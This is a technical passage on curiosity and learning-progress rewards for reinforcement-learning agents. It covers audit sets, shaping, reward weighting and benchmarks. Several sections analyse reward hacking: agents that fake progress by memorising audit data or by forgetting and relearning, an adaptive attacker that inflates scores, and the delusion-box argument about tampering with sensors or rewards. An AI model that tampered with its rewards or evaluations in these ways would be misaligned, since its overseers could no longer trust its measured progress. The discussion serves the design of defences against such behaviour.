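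Graves, Bellemare and colleagues (2017), in *Automated Curriculum Learning for Neural Networks*, worked out the size of that flaw. They used progress to decide which task a network should practise next. For small training steps, if the reward is the fall in loss on the example that the network has just trained on, then

**average reward = true progress + learning rate × variance of the gradient**

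The variance is high when examples push the model's parameters in very different directions, as they do in a room full of noise. If two tasks offer equal true progress, the agent will prefer the noisier one.

Testing the network on a fresh example from the same task removes this bias but makes the reward more erratic. It doesn't stop an agent from practising worthless tasks, because the reward still measures progress on whichever task the agent picked.

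### Memorising the audit set

The designer usually cares about more cases than an audit set can hold, such as every puzzle of a certain kind, so the set has to be a random sample of them. Let Δ be the largest difference between the loss on the sample and the loss over all the cases, for any model that the agent could end up with. At the start, the measured loss may be too high by Δ at most, and at the end it may be too low by Δ at most. Therefore

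**total reward ≤ true improvement + 2Δ**

This bound doesn't depend on the number of training steps because the intermediate measurements cancel, leaving only the first and last. The limit on faked progress is therefore the same whether an agent trains for a day or a year, as long as Δ covers every model it could reach in either case.

How big Δ is depends on how many models that is. If there are N of them, and the sample contains n independent cases, then with probability 1 − δ

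**Δ ≤ R × √(ln(2N/δ) / (2n))**

where R is the largest possible loss on one case. With R = 4.6, a thousand models, 512 cases and a 5% chance of error, Δ is at most 0.47, so the agent could fake up to 0.94. A sample 100 times as large would cut this to 0.094. When Mittal and Gupta measured the largest difference for small families of models, it shrank roughly with the square root of the sample size, as the formula predicts.

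For neural networks, the formula is nearly useless. A network with a million parameters of 32 bits each has 2 to the power of 32 million possible settings. With 512 cases, the formula would allow about 1,350 units of false progress, although the loss can't fall by more than 4.6. Training presumably reaches only a tiny fraction of those settings, but nobody knows in advance which ones. Mittal and Gupta accept that the bound is uninformative once a model can memorise the whole audit set.

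A model can earn a large reward by memorising the audit set, even as it gets worse on fresh cases. In one experiment, a model trained directly on an audit set of 24 cases had a measured progress of 2.39, but its true change on fresh cases was −1.50. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because Δ is very large for such a model.

Scores can reveal information about the audit data even if the data is kept out of the training set. In a test with an audit set of 200 cases and 8,000 rounds of feedback, an adaptive attacker that saw only the scores overstated its progress by 3.24, about twice the calculated limit of 1.64. It exceeded the limit in all 20 runs, so the attack presumably reached models that the researchers' estimate of Δ didn't cover. Rounding the scores, computing each one from a fresh subsample, or using an audit set of at least 3,200 cases kept the overstatement below the limit in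 every run.

These defences make the reward less informative. If a program reports the loss to the nearest 0.1, an agent that improves by 0.01 per step will typically get nothing for nine steps and 0.1 on the tenth, with no sign of which step helped. A slow learner would find it hard to tell from this reward what to practise.

### How much the audited reward helped

A reward that an agent can't fake may still be a poor guide to what it should practise. Mittal and Gupta therefore compared several rewards on puzzles in which a model has to transform one coloured grid into another. There were 24 families of puzzles with rules that the model could learn and 8 that were pure noise. At each of 5,000 steps, a scheduler chose one family for the model to train on, and it favoured families that had earned more reward. Only the reward differed between the main versions. Accuracy here is the share of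 the active cells (presumably those that aren't padding) that the model got right on an audit set at the end:

| How the scheduler chose | Accuracy | Share of practice on noise |
|---|---|---|
| Only learnable families | 0.391 ± 0.005 | 0% |
| Signed progress on the audit set | 0.387 ± 0.006 | 21.9% |
| Uniformly at random | 0.376 ± 0.005 | 25.0% |
| Random network distillation | 0.371 ± 0.004 | 25.1% |
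| Each family in turn | 0.371 ± 0.006 | 25.0% |
| Intrinsic curiosity module | 0.347 ± 0.009 | 17.9% |
| Prediction error | 0.338 ± 0.026 | 50.4% |

The audited reward gained only 0.011 over choosing at random. With 20 runs of each version, the difference is probably real, but a designer would have to decide whether it justifies testing the model on an audit set after every step. The comparison also somewhat favours the audited reward, because only that reward used information about the kind of test used to rank the rewards.

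Even a scheduler that knew which families were noise and avoided them completely did only 0.015 better than random choice, so there was little to gain from avoiding noise. Mittal and Gupta acknowledge that the lead in accuracy is narrow and say that the more robust difference is in how much practice the rewards wasted on noise. That is true of the comparison with prediction error, which spent half its practice on noise. But the intrinsic curiosity module wasted less practice than the audited reward and still finished well behind random choice, so avoiding noise can't fully explain the ranking.

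Graves and colleagues had also found uniform sampling "a surprisingly strong benchmark". They suspect that when a network trains equally on all tasks, the tasks on which it is improving fastest produce the strongest gradients, so training already favours those tasks to some extent.

Their other results are less favourable to an audit set. In ordinary training, the most consistent reward was the biased one, which tests the network on the example it has just trained on. On 20 sets of simple reasoning questions, this reward clearly beat uniform sampling. Testing on a fresh example from the same task helped less, and the remaining measures did no better than uniform sampling or did worse. Graves and colleagues concluded that it is best to measure progress on the task at hand. The two sets of results may be compatible, because the reasoning questions had definite answers, which left little noise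 for the biased measure to reward. Scores from a single fresh example also vary much more than scores from a large fixed set. A designer who controls the list of tasks and knows they are all learnable may have little need for an audit set.

### Agents that can alter their own observations

An agent that acts in the world might also tamper with its sensors. Ring and Orseau study this in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* with a thought experiment about a "delusion box" that sits between the world and the agent. The agent can load any program into the box, and the program converts the world's output into the agent's observations. At first, the box passes everything through unchanged.

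Four idealised agents are based on AIXI, a theoretical agent too demanding for any real computer to run. All four plan in the same way but value different things.

A reward-seeking agent reads its reward from its observations, so it programs the box to show the maximum reward of 1 forever. If it expects an average reward of r without the box, it will do this no later than when it gives the box's existence a probability above

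**1 / (2 − r)**

which is two-thirds if r is 0.5. A goal-seeking agent feeds itself the observations that count as success. A prediction-seeking agent has the box produce a sequence that is easy to predict, which amounts to building its own dark room.

A knowledge-seeking agent starts with a very large set of possible environments and gains by ruling out as many of them as it can. The box doesn't help it do this, because the agent wrote the program and so learns little from its output, and the program hides the more complicated world outside while it runs. A reward-seeking agent, by contrast, values a forged reward as much as a real one. Ring and Orseau conclude that the knowledge-seeking agent will not use the box consistently.

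The conclusion has limits. Ring and Orseau call their reasoning "arguments" rather than proofs, and the argument about knowledge applies to an agent that already knows its environment and plans accordingly. They only expect that a learning agent would come to behave the same way. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) adds the condition that the box's programs must not be able to produce random observations, because otherwise the agent could use the box to make noise.

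The original knowledge-seeking agent chooses actions that make its observations as unpredictable as possible, so it is vulnerable to the noisy television problem. *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments* (Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter, 2013) describes a version that values information gain instead and shows that it doesn't treat noise as information. *AIXIjs* (2017) demonstrates the difference in a small grid world with a source of noise next to the starting point. The agents that sought unpredictable observations stayed and watched the noise, while the agent that sought information gain explored normally.

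A curious agent can still have a reason to deceive itself, because the progress reward in a practical system is much cruder than the knowledge in these arguments. Suppose an agent earns a reward whenever its world model gets better at predicting what its sensors report. It could load the box with a simple pattern, earn the reward for learning it, and then load another. An ideal knowledge-seeking agent would account for having written the patterns itself, but an ordinary world model doesn't have access to the policy's plans.

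*Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) makes a different objection, that knowledge-seeking agents have very specialised aims, whereas designers need a safeguard for agents with other jobs. One proposal is to compute the reward from the agent's beliefs about the world instead of its latest observation. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) illustrates this with an agent that collects diamonds and can tape pictures of diamonds over its camera lens. If the agent's model keeps track of where the real diamonds are, the pictures don't change its beliefs, so it gets no reward for them.

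If a reward depends on the agent's beliefs, the program that computes it has to interpret those beliefs correctly. Further training can change how a model represents a belief. For example, a model might at first represent 90% confidence that a diamond is on the left as (0.9, 0.1) and later as (0.1, 0.9), and a fixed reward function would interpret the second version as the opposite belief. This is a problem for a curious agent because its world model changes all the time.

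An audit set avoids both problems because it bypasses the agent's sensors and needs only the model's predictions. The test data stay the same even if the agent manipulates what it observes. But the audit works only if the agent can't change the data, the test program or the resulting score. Mittal and Gupta assume the agent can't, but don't show how to prevent it.

### Who chooses the audit set

A fixed audit set stops the agent from deciding what counts as progress, but the designer then has to decide. Suppose the audit set for the corridor has 90 patterns from the rule room and 10 from the locked room. Learning the rule room completely lowers the average loss by 1.8 bits, and learning the locked room completely lowers it by 0.2. The locked room contains just as much to learn, but the agent earns a ninth as much for learning it, perhaps only because the designer found it harder to collect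 examples there. If the set had no patterns from the locked room, the agent would earn nothing for learning it.

It would be worse to treat the rule as just a stepping stone and audit only the locked room. The agent would get no reward during the 14 visits to the rule room that open the lock, so it would have no reason to make them. Graves and colleagues make a similar point about testing a network only on its final, difficult task. Early in training, the network can't improve on that task and should practise something easier.

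Audit data is harder to design for new concepts than for new rooms, because a designer can't write test questions for an idea that nobody has had yet. If the agent discovers a regularity that doesn't affect the audit data, it gets no reward. If learning the regularity makes the model slightly worse on that data, the reward is negative, and the agent has a reason to forget its discovery. Mittal and Gupta say that their theorem doesn't show that the audit set covers everything its users care about.

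Herrmann and Schmidhuber observe that whether progress is a sensible measure of interest depends on the objective the designer picks, and that some objectives aren't rich enough for open-ended learning. They also hold that a truly open-ended learner can't depend on people to filter its data or design its lessons. If people choose the audit set, the agent still depends on them, but letting the agent choose it would again give the agent ways to fake progress.

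Updating the audit set from time to time is a compromise, but gains and losses cancel only within one version of the set. If the designer dropped a topic and later restored it, the agent could forget the topic in between without penalty and earn a second reward for relearning it.

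## Combining the reward with a task and a discount rate

The designer has to add the progress reward to the task reward, decide how much later rewards count, and pass the total to a learning algorithm, which usually assumes that the reward function doesn't change over time. Any of these steps can ruin a progress reward, even one that the agent can't fake.

### The weight on the intrinsic reward

Suppose an agent in the noise room can either stay or take an exit that is worth 1 point and ends the episode. Its intrinsic reward is the prediction error of 3 bits, and the weight β is 0.1, so staying earns 0.3 per step, which looks small next to 1 point. But the agent maximises its whole future reward. With a discount of 0.9, each reward counts for 90% as much if it comes one step later, and an endless stream of 0.3 is worth

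**0.3 + 0.27 + 0.243 + … = 0.3 / (1 − 0.9) = 3**

The policy that maximizes the total reward is therefore to stay forever and never finish the task. Leaving is better only if β is below 1/30.

An intrinsic reward that fades only delays the task. Suppose the agent is in the rule room, with the same exit and a reward for learning progress. Waiting one more step reduces the exit's value from 1 point to 0.9. If the weight β is 0.1, the first visit earns only 0.02, so an agent that knows about the exit leaves without learning anything. If β is 1, it stays for seven visits, because the eighth would earn less than 0.1. For an agent that doesn't know about the locked room to stay for all 14 visits, β has to be about 2.

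*BAMDP Shaping* (Lidayan, Dennis and Russell, 2025) tested a lasting bonus on an agent with 100 levers, one of which gave 10 points per pull. The bonus was ten times the entropy of the agent's last ten pulls, so it rewarded variety. Always pulling the right lever earns 10 points per step and no bonus. Cycling through the right lever and nine others earns an average of 1 point per step from the task, plus a bonus of about 23 per step (using natural logarithms). In the experiment, the agent kept switching between the right lever and others.

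A designer can lower β during training, but has to guess how long exploration will take. *Intrinsic Exploration as Multi-Objective RL* (2020) points out that a new β affects only future rewards, so the agent's estimates of each action's value still include bonuses weighted by the old β.

### Putting the two rewards on one scale

The same β can be too high in one environment and too low in another, because the size of an intrinsic reward depends on the environment and on how much the agent has learned. For random network distillation, Burda and colleagues divided the intrinsic reward by a running estimate of the standard deviation of the intrinsic returns. They also limited each task reward to between −1 and 1, and gave the task reward twice the weight of the intrinsic reward.

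*Scheduled Intrinsic Drive* (2019) compares the rewards over the whole future instead. If the intrinsic reward averages 0.01 per step and the discount is 0.99, its discounted sum over an endless future is 0.01/(1 − 0.99) = 1. The method multiplies the task reward, which is always 0 or 1, by three times this sum. The factor of three allows for the discount on a distant goal. In the paper's tests, this worked better than using fixed weights between 0.001 and 1 or dividing by a running standard deviation.

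Normalisation can also stop a reward from fading. If every progress reward halves and the running estimate of the standard deviation halves too, the normalised reward returns to its old size. Once the agent has learned everything, only measurement noise remains, and dividing by a very small standard deviation magnifies it. A designer who wants the reward to fade could fix the divisor after an initial period.

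### Separate value estimates

Most reinforcement learning algorithms estimate the value of a state, which is the reward the agent can expect from that state onwards. Because the total return is the sum of the task return and the intrinsic return, one network can estimate the two separately and add them. Burda and colleagues did this to treat the two rewards differently.

With a discount factor of 0.999, a reward 300 steps away keeps 74% of its value, compared with 5% at 0.99. In Montezuma's Revenge, raising the discount factor for the task reward from 0.99 to 0.999 greatly improved the scores, but raising it for the intrinsic reward as well made them worse.

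The other difference was what happens when a game ends. Burda and colleagues describe a player who tries a risky manoeuvre to reach a suspected secret room. If her future reward drops to zero when she dies, she will be too cautious, since dying only means replaying the earlier part of the game. They therefore let the intrinsic return continue into the next game. The task return has to stop, because otherwise an agent could collect an early reward, die deliberately and repeat. Letting the intrinsic return continue led agents to explore more rooms, although their average scores hardly changed.

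Estimating the two returns separately did not help by itself. When both returns stopped at the end of the game, a single estimate did slightly better. *When should agents explore?* (2021) adds that learning to predict a second reward gives the network extra training, so comparing agents with one and two estimates can be misleading.

### Rewards that change as the agent learns

A count bonus shrinks with every visit to a room, although the room looks the same, so an agent that observes only the room can't tell which reward to expect. Creus Castanyer, Romoff and Berseth (2023), in *Improving Intrinsic Exploration by Creating Stationary Objectives*, compare this to a game whose rewards differ between odd and even steps. A player who can't tell which kind of step it is can't play optimally, even after unlimited practice. Standard algorithms have the same difficulty when a bonus depends on hidden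 counts, because their guarantees assume a fixed relationship between states and rewards.

Their remedy is to include the counts, or a summary of them, in the agent's observations, so that the bonus depends only on things the agent can see. They tested this in a maze where reaching the goal took 75 coordinated actions. Agents without a bonus never reached it. Three of the learning algorithms came close to the best possible score, but only when they could observe the counts, even though one of the three had a memory and could in principle have kept count itself.

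The results were less consistent on DeepSea, another test with a rare reward. There, Creus Castanyer and colleagues compared their method with training separate policies for exploring and for doing the task. With the learning algorithm DQN, observing the counts raised the average score on the largest version from 0.10 to 0.42. With PPO, agents with separate policies scored 0.63 on the second-largest version, while agents that observed the counts scored 0.07.

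Progress rewards are harder to treat this way because they depend on all the parameters of the world model, which are far too many for the policy to observe. Giving the policy a short summary, such as the recent error in each room, might help, but it would leave out much of what determines the next reward.

A designer can also slow the change. Burda and colleagues found that collecting experience from more copies of a game at once improved scores. They point out that the policy has to find and use each bonus before it disappears. With 128 copies, they trained the predictor on a quarter of the experience so that the bonus would not fade faster than it had with 32.

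### Frontiers that the agent leaves behind

A fading bonus can also make an agent abandon a place it has only partly explored. *Go-Explore* (2019) calls this detachment and illustrates it with an agent that starts between two mazes. The agent explores part of the west maze, then wanders into the east maze and follows the bonuses there. When it has used those up, the far end of the west maze is still unexplored, but the bonuses on the way there are gone.

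Suppose the agent has walked that route 400 times and the unexplored part begins 50 steps in. A count bonus along the route is 1/√400 = 0.05 per step. The first new state still has a bonus of 1, but a discount of 0.9 reduces this to about 0.005 at the entrance. The agent may also have forgotten the way, because training in the east maze can overwrite what it learned in the west. *First return, then explore* (2020) points out that an agent that needed bonuses to find the frontier the first time will fail to find it again without them.

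Go-Explore keeps an archive of interesting states and how to reach them. It picks a state, returns there without exploring on the way, and then explores. This prevents derailment, in which random exploratory actions keep an agent from getting back to a promising state.

A simpler remedy from 1990, Dyna-Q+, gives a bonus that grows with the time since the agent last visited a state, as *Five Properties of Specific Curiosity You Didn't Know Curious Machines Should Have* (2022) describes. In the corridor with four doors, this would bring the agent back to the locked room after the lock opened. But the bonus never disappears for good, so it would also keep sending the agent back to the blank room and the noise room.

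### Rewarding differences in a score

Potential-based shaping is a way to guide an agent without changing which policy is best for the task. The designer gives each state a score, called its potential, and each step earns

**shaping reward = discount × potential of the new state − potential of the old state**

Suppose the potential measures how close an agent is to an exit, and the agent steps from a potential of 4 to 5 and back, with a discount of 0.9. The rewards are 0.9 × 5 − 4 = 0.5 and 0.9 × 4 − 5 = −1.4. After discounting the second, the total is 0.5 − 1.26 = −0.76. Standing still at 4 for two steps earns −0.4 each time, which also totals −0.76 after discounting the second reward. The agent therefore gains nothing by walking back and forth instead of standing still. Andrew Ng and colleagues proved in 1999 that this kind of shaping preserves the best policy in every Markov decision process.

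A potential that depends only on the agent's location can't reward it for learning. Lidayan and colleagues let the potential depend on the agent's entire history, and therefore on what it knows. They call the framework Bayes-adaptive because it treats learning as a decision problem in which the agent's information is part of the state. In the lever experiment, the potential was the number of different levers the agent had tried. The agent tried more levers than it did without a bonus, then settled on the right one.

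They prove that, for ordinary training, a potential that never falls and has an upper limit eventually leaves the best policy almost unchanged. Such a potential must eventually stop rising by any meaningful amount, after which it can't make a bad policy look much better than a good one. The proof assumes all episodes have the same length. If an episode ends early, the designer has to add the missing steps' shaping rewards at the end.

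Prediction error doesn't meet this condition, because it goes up and down. Lidayan and colleagues therefore replace the curiosity reward of Pathak and colleagues with two potentials. One is the error of a fixed model on the agent's current state, which encourages the agent to visit unfamiliar places. The other is the world model's best accuracy so far on a fixed set of test cases, smoothed over time. The agent can't raise its best accuracy by forgetting and relearning, but it isn't penalized for forgetting.

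They tested the replacement in a row of eight states. The agent started at one end, the task reward was at the other, and a noisy television near the start moved the agent at random between two states. When the original curiosity reward had a large enough weight, the agent watched the television and collected almost no task reward. With the two potentials, it learned to reach the task reward sooner than an agent without a bonus. However, the researchers set the fixed model's errors by hand and made them largest in the half that contained the task reward. The test therefore shows that the agent escapes the television, but not that the method finds useful places by itself.

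Their larger test used Mountain Car, where the car must first climb the opposite slope to gain enough speed to get out of the valley. The agent loses 1 point per step until it reaches the goal, and each episode lasts up to 200 steps. The researchers tried three bonuses, with ten runs of each:

| Bonus based on | Result |
|---|---|
| Current distance from the valley floor, paid directly | The car got further early on but learned to avoid the goal and keep collecting the bonus |
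| Current distance, as a potential | The best policy was preserved, but learning was no faster |
| Greatest distance so far, smoothed, as a potential | The car learned to reach the goal sooner |

Lidayan and colleagues suggest that the second bonus failed because it penalised the car for rolling back, which the car has to do to build up speed. The third bonus has no such penalty, but it still depends on the designer knowing that distance matters, so its success isn't evidence that a general measure of learning would work as well.

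### What a discount does to progress

Signed progress cancels when an agent learns something and then forgets it, but only if later rewards count as much as earlier ones. With a discount of 0.9, gaining 0.2 bits and losing them one step later earns

**0.2 − 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.02**

Repeating this forever earns 0.02/(1 − 0.81), or about 0.105. Learning the same thing once and keeping it earns 0.2, so the agent still does better by remembering. But the agent now earns a positive reward from a policy that leaves it knowing nothing, and it may prefer that policy to slow, lasting learning whose reward comes much later.

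The shaping formula restores the cancellation. If the potential is the number of bits by which the agent has reduced its error, gaining 0.2 bits earns 0.9 × 0.2 − 0 = 0.18. Losing them earns 0 − 0.2 = −0.2, which counts as −0.18 after discounting, so the total is zero.

This repair also removes the incentive to learn. An agent that gains 0.2 bits and keeps them receives a reward of 0.18 at first, then 0.9 × 0.2 − 0.2 = −0.02 at every later step. Discounted over an endless future, these negative rewards add up to −0.18, so the total is again zero. Lidayan and colleagues show that, for every policy, the shaping rewards over an endless discounted run add up to minus the starting potential. Without a task reward, the agent therefore does equally well whether it learns everything or nothing.

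Shaping can still help a practical agent, because its early value estimates are wrong. In the lever experiment, which had no end and used a discount of 0.9, the bonus made the agent try more levers even though in theory it favoured no policy. But this exploration depends on the agent not yet having learned that the bonus will cancel out.

The incentive remains if the run has a fixed length and no discount. The shaping reward is then the new potential minus the old, and the total is the agent's knowledge at the end minus its knowledge at the start. In a run of 20 visits, staying in the blank room earns 0, and so does learning and then forgetting everything learned. Spending all 20 visits in the rule room earns 1.76 bits. The best plan is 14 visits to the rule room and 6 to the locked room, which earns 2.48 bits.

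In a discounted run of fixed length, part of the incentive remains because no later reward cancels the final potential. With a discount of 0.9, about 12% of the final potential remains after 20 steps and less than 0.003% after 100. With the discount of 0.99 used in Mountain Car, about 13% remains after 200 steps. Designers often set the potential to zero at the end of an episode to preserve the best policy, but this would also remove the remaining incentive. Lidayan and colleagues consider setting it to zero inappropriate for knowledge, which is still useful when the next episode begins.

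### Rewarding actions or choosing tasks

A designer can avoid the discount problem by using progress to choose the next training task instead of rewarding actions. The policy then trains only on the task rewards. The scheduler that Mittal and Gupta used with their audited reward works in this way. It gives each source of training data a weight, usually picks sources in proportion to their weights, and sometimes picks one at random. After training on a source, it updates that source's weight:

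**new weight = old weight × exp(η × progress / probability of picking the source)**

where η controls how fast the weights change. Dividing by the probability makes up for the fact that the scheduler seldom tries some sources. Progress of 0.02 on a source with a 10% chance of being picked counts as 0.2.

Choosing tasks also makes it easier to tell what caused the progress. If the agent trains on one task between two measurements, any change in the audit loss comes from that training. If it has taken 1,000 different actions between measurements, the learning algorithm has to determine which ones led to useful data. But Mittal and Gupta warn that if a scheduler's score can be exploited, the scheduler will become efficient at exploiting it.

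Task choice is preferable when the designer can list the tasks and start any of them at will, as in simulated environments or sets of mathematics problems. It doesn't help an agent reach something new within a task. In Montezuma's Revenge, the designer can't schedule practice in a room the agent has never reached, unless the game can be started there. Without that ability, a reward for actions is more useful because it can encourage the agent to travel to the room. In principle, it can also teach a far-sighted agent to study the rule room for the sake of the locked room, whereas this scheduler credits each source only with its immediate progress.

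Task choice can also be combined with a reward for actions. The most successful Minecraft agent combined it with an exploration bonus. The bonus may have helped that agent more than the choice of goals did, because choosing a goal more often helps little until the agent has found a way to reach it by chance.

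## Testing the reward and comparing it with others

An agent can collect a steady intrinsic reward without learning anything, so the designer needs a test environment where they know what there is to learn and when, but the agent does not.

### A test with known answers

The corridor with four doors has the four kinds of place that such a test needs. A full test has more of each and goes like this:

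1. Build an environment in which some parts are learnable, some are random, some are already familiar to the agent, and some aren't learnable yet.
2. Choose the moment at which the last kind becomes learnable. Vary it from run to run, don't signal it to the agent, and in some runs keep those parts shut to the end.
3. Set aside test data from every part, and a list of goals that the agent never practises.
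4. Run three versions of the agent. One follows the intrinsic reward, one visits all parts equally often (uniform sampling), and one receives an up-to-date list of the parts where it can learn.
5. Give all three the same world model, learning algorithm and amount of experience, and tune the uniform agent as carefully as the curious one.
6. Repeat the test from many random starts, leaving out the runs that guided the tuning.

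The uniform agent shows how much an agent learns without choosing, and the informed agent shows roughly how much good choices could add. Together they provide a scale:

**score = (uniform agent's error − curious agent's error) / (uniform agent's error − informed agent's error)**

A score of 0 means the reward did no better than uniform sampling, and 1 means it did as well as the list.

In the corridor, suppose that each agent makes 100 visits. The uniform agent cycles through the blank, rule, noise and locked rooms. The informed agent makes 14 visits to the rule room and 14 to the locked room, then alternates between them. Two other agents follow learning progress, starting in the rule room. One never looks elsewhere. The other makes two visits to each of the other three rooms after every 24 visits to its favourite. With exact measurements, the results are:

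| Agent | Visits to the blank and noise rooms | Error left in the rule and locked rooms (bits) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 50 | 0.71 | 0 |
| Informed | 0 | 0.02 | 1 |
| Progress, never looks elsewhere | 0 | 2.00 | −1.9 |
| Progress, with return visits | 12 | 0.05 | 0.96 |

The third agent wastes no visits on noise and still does far worse than uniform sampling, because it never finds out that the locked room has opened.

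The score can also make a trivial advantage look large. Mittal and Gupta's audited reward would score about 0.7, but their informed scheduler beat uniform sampling by only 0.015 in accuracy. A designer should therefore report the errors as well as the score.

### What to measure

The share of time an agent spends on noise is the easiest thing to measure, and it quickly reveals a noisy television problem. But it is a poor measure of what the agent learned elsewhere, as the third agent shows.

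Error on the held-out data measures that directly. In the random parts, the designer should subtract the error that even a perfect model would make, which is known because the designer built the noise. Otherwise the noise room adds 3 bits to every agent's error and hides the differences between agents.

The measure for skills is the agent's success rate on goals it never practised. The designer has to choose these goals, because an agent that picks its own can look competent by repeating the few it has mastered. Detecting a difference of 0.1 in success rate between two agents can take about 200 attempts by each.

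Measuring retention requires a second test after a break. If the error in one part falls to 0.1 bits and climbs back to 0.5 while the agent practises elsewhere, the agent has forgotten 0.4 bits. A single test at the end can miss this if the agent practised that part last.

The delay is the number of steps between a part becoming learnable and the agent starting to visit it more often. In the corridor, the locked room's error falls between 12 and 16 visits after the lock opens for the agent with return visits. Shorter delays usually require more checks, so some runs should keep the part shut. An agent that checks constantly will detect an opening almost at once, but it will waste a lot of practice in those runs.

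When a reward fails the test, these measurements narrow down the cause:

| Symptom | Likely cause | Next check |
|---|---|---|
| The agent keeps visiting random parts | The reward includes irreducible error | Average the reward over many visits to a random part; it should be near zero |
| The agent settles in a familiar part | The reward charges for surprise, or a novelty bonus keeps resetting | Compare the average reward in familiar and learnable parts |
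| The agent visits all parts about equally | Measurement noise hides the progress | Recalculate the reward from a recorded run with longer averaging windows |
| The reward keeps coming but held-out error stays flat | The agent is relearning, or scoring itself on data it chose | Add up signed progress on an audit set |
| Held-out error is low but unseen goals fail | The agent learned to predict but not to act, or memorised the practised goals | Test new goals that need the same skill |
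| Old parts get worse | New practice overwrites old learning | Resume practice on one old part and see how fast it recovers |
| The agent ignores a newly opened part | It expects no progress there and doesn't check | Force 20 visits; if the reward rises, the agent needs more return visits |
| The agent chooses well but its error stays high | The world model learns badly | Train the same model on the informed agent's data |

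The last check is useful whatever the symptom, because no intrinsic reward will fix a world model that does badly even on the informed agent's data.

### Fourteen rewards and two kinds of learner

Linke, Ady and colleagues (2020), in *Adapting Behavior via Intrinsic Reward*, compared 14 rewards in a test of this type. The agent's only decision is which of several changing numbers to look at next. Each number has its own small learner, which keeps an estimate and corrects it after every look:

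**new estimate = old estimate + step size × (observed number − old estimate)**

A "constant" never changes, so the agent can learn it in a few looks. A "distractor" varies randomly around a fixed average, so the agent has nothing more to learn once it knows that average. A "drifter" moves a little on every step, whether or not the agent is looking, so the agent has to keep checking it. The test scores each estimate against the number's true average, so an agent that knows a distractor's average has no error on it.

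The first experiment had one constant, two distractors and one drifter. A good agent would soon move on from the constant and the distractors and spend most of its time on the drifter.

Linke and colleagues ran the test with two kinds of learner. One had a fixed step size, and the other used Autostep, which lowers the step size when errors keep switching between positive and negative, as they do when an estimate is responding to noise. If the errors keep the same sign, the estimate is lagging behind, and Autostep keeps the step size high. They call a learner "introspective" if it adjusts its own rate of learning in this way.

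Introspective learners cut the error to about half. With them, five of the rewards gave these results, averaged over 200 runs:

| What the agent was rewarded for | Error |
|---|---|
| How far the estimate just moved ("weight change") | 0.108 |
| Average recent error, relative to its usual spread | 0.109 |
| Change in how much the estimate varies | 0.110 |
| Change in average squared error between two windows, in either direction | 0.124 |
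| Latest squared error | 0.292 |

The winning reward, the distance an estimate moves, equals the step size times the error, which is also the formula for the simplified version of Schmidhuber's 1991 reward. That reward kept the agent looking at distractors when the step size was fixed, but Autostep shrinks the step size on a distractor and so shrinks the reward. An error of 1 gives a reward of 0.5 when the step size is 0.5, but only 0.001 when the step size is 0.001. Linke and colleagues conclude that designers should build better learners and keep the reward simple.

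The fourth reward in the table is the closest to learning progress as intelligent adaptive curiosity measures it, and it led the agent to look at all four numbers about equally. The best reward reduced the error by only 13% compared with this nearly uniform sampling, much less than changing the learner did. Rewarding squared error had a larger effect than choosing the best reward, more than doubling the error.

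Progress probably did badly because a drifter keeps changing, so the learner has to keep working to follow it even after its error stops falling. The progress reward could lead the agent to the drifter if the learners were slow enough to lag behind, but then the estimates were worse. In a second experiment with fixed step sizes, the slowest learners made the agent's choices look nearly ideal but left an error of 0.650, while the fastest led to uniform choices and an error of 0.300. This ranking therefore applies more to worlds that keep changing than to places like the rule room, where learning lowers the error permanently.

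That second experiment also changed the numbers' roles without warning after 50,000 steps. A distractor and the constant became drifters, the other distractor became a constant, and the old drifter became a distractor. With introspective learners, rewarding weight change still led to nearly ideal choices, so the agent noticed that a noisy number had become worth following. But a neglected drifter is easier to notice than the change in the locked room. After 1,000 steps, the drifter has typically moved about 10 units, ten times the usual size of the noise, so a single look reveals the change. A single look at the locked room doesn't, because the error is 2 bits both before and after the lock opens.

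The third experiment had eight numbers and added an agent that sampled them uniformly. One number usually stayed the same but occasionally jumped by about 10. Rewarding weight change again gave the lowest error. Two other rewards, one based on the variance of the estimates and the other on approximate information gain, eventually kept the agent on the jumping number almost all the time, and both did worse than uniform sampling. Linke and colleagues think the information gain reward failed because its formula assumed the wrong kind of randomness. A reward with good theoretical support can therefore still fail when it is approximated.

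There are two reasons to be cautious about the winning reward, weight change. Linke and colleagues tried over 50,000 combinations of settings and reported each reward's results with its best settings, which isn't practical with a large model. Their learners were also separate, so learning to estimate one number couldn't worsen the estimate of another. In a shared neural network it could, and because weight change is always positive, an agent could earn reward by forgetting and relearning. They acknowledge that this test can't show whether the approach would work in a large system.

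### Exploration bonuses across Atari games

Published systems are hard to compare because they usually differ in more than the intrinsic reward. So in *Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment*, Taïga, Fedus and colleagues (2019) used one learning algorithm, Rainbow, and changed only the exploration bonus. In this setting, the recent bonuses brought no significant improvement in Montezuma's Revenge or the other Atari games known for difficult exploration.

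A fuller version, *On Bonus-Based Exploration Methods in the Arcade Learning Environment* (Taïga, Fedus and colleagues, 2021), appeared at a conference in 2020. The researchers found that the bonuses raised scores in Montezuma's Revenge but otherwise gave no meaningful gains over ε-greedy exploration, in which the agent takes a random action from time to time. The bonuses that worked best in Montezuma's Revenge often did worse than ε-greedy in games where exploration is easy, even after the researchers tuned them for those games. In games where exploration is hard, none of the methods benefited from training for 1 billion frames instead of 200 million.

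Taïga and colleagues suggest that much of the earlier progress on Montezuma's Revenge may have come from changes to the neural networks rather than from better exploration. If so, researchers had wrongly credited the exploration bonus for those gains, and focusing on one game had kept them from noticing the mistake.

The study is now mainly of historical interest, because it leaves out the newer progress rewards and environments with added noise. The tests by Hou and colleagues, Bhaskara and Wang, and Mittal and Gupta cover part of what it omits. But in the last two, the learnable parts are learnable from the start and the random parts stay random, so neither test measures how soon an agent notices that a lock has been opened.

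### What people choose to learn

Psychologists have made similar comparisons in people, and the results seem to support several different rewards. Kidd and colleagues reported in 2012 that infants attend most to visual sequences that are neither too simple nor too complex. A reward based on a difficulty band would explain this preference, but so could one based on learning progress, because infants may learn fastest from the same sequences.

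An activity that nobody can learn helps to test whether people choose activities for their difficulty or for the progress they make. People who prefer intermediate difficulty should keep practising it if they get it right about half the time, while people who prefer progress should give it up. Ten and colleagues (2021) let adults choose repeatedly among four activities, including one that nobody could learn. Both current performance and learning progress influenced the participants' choices.

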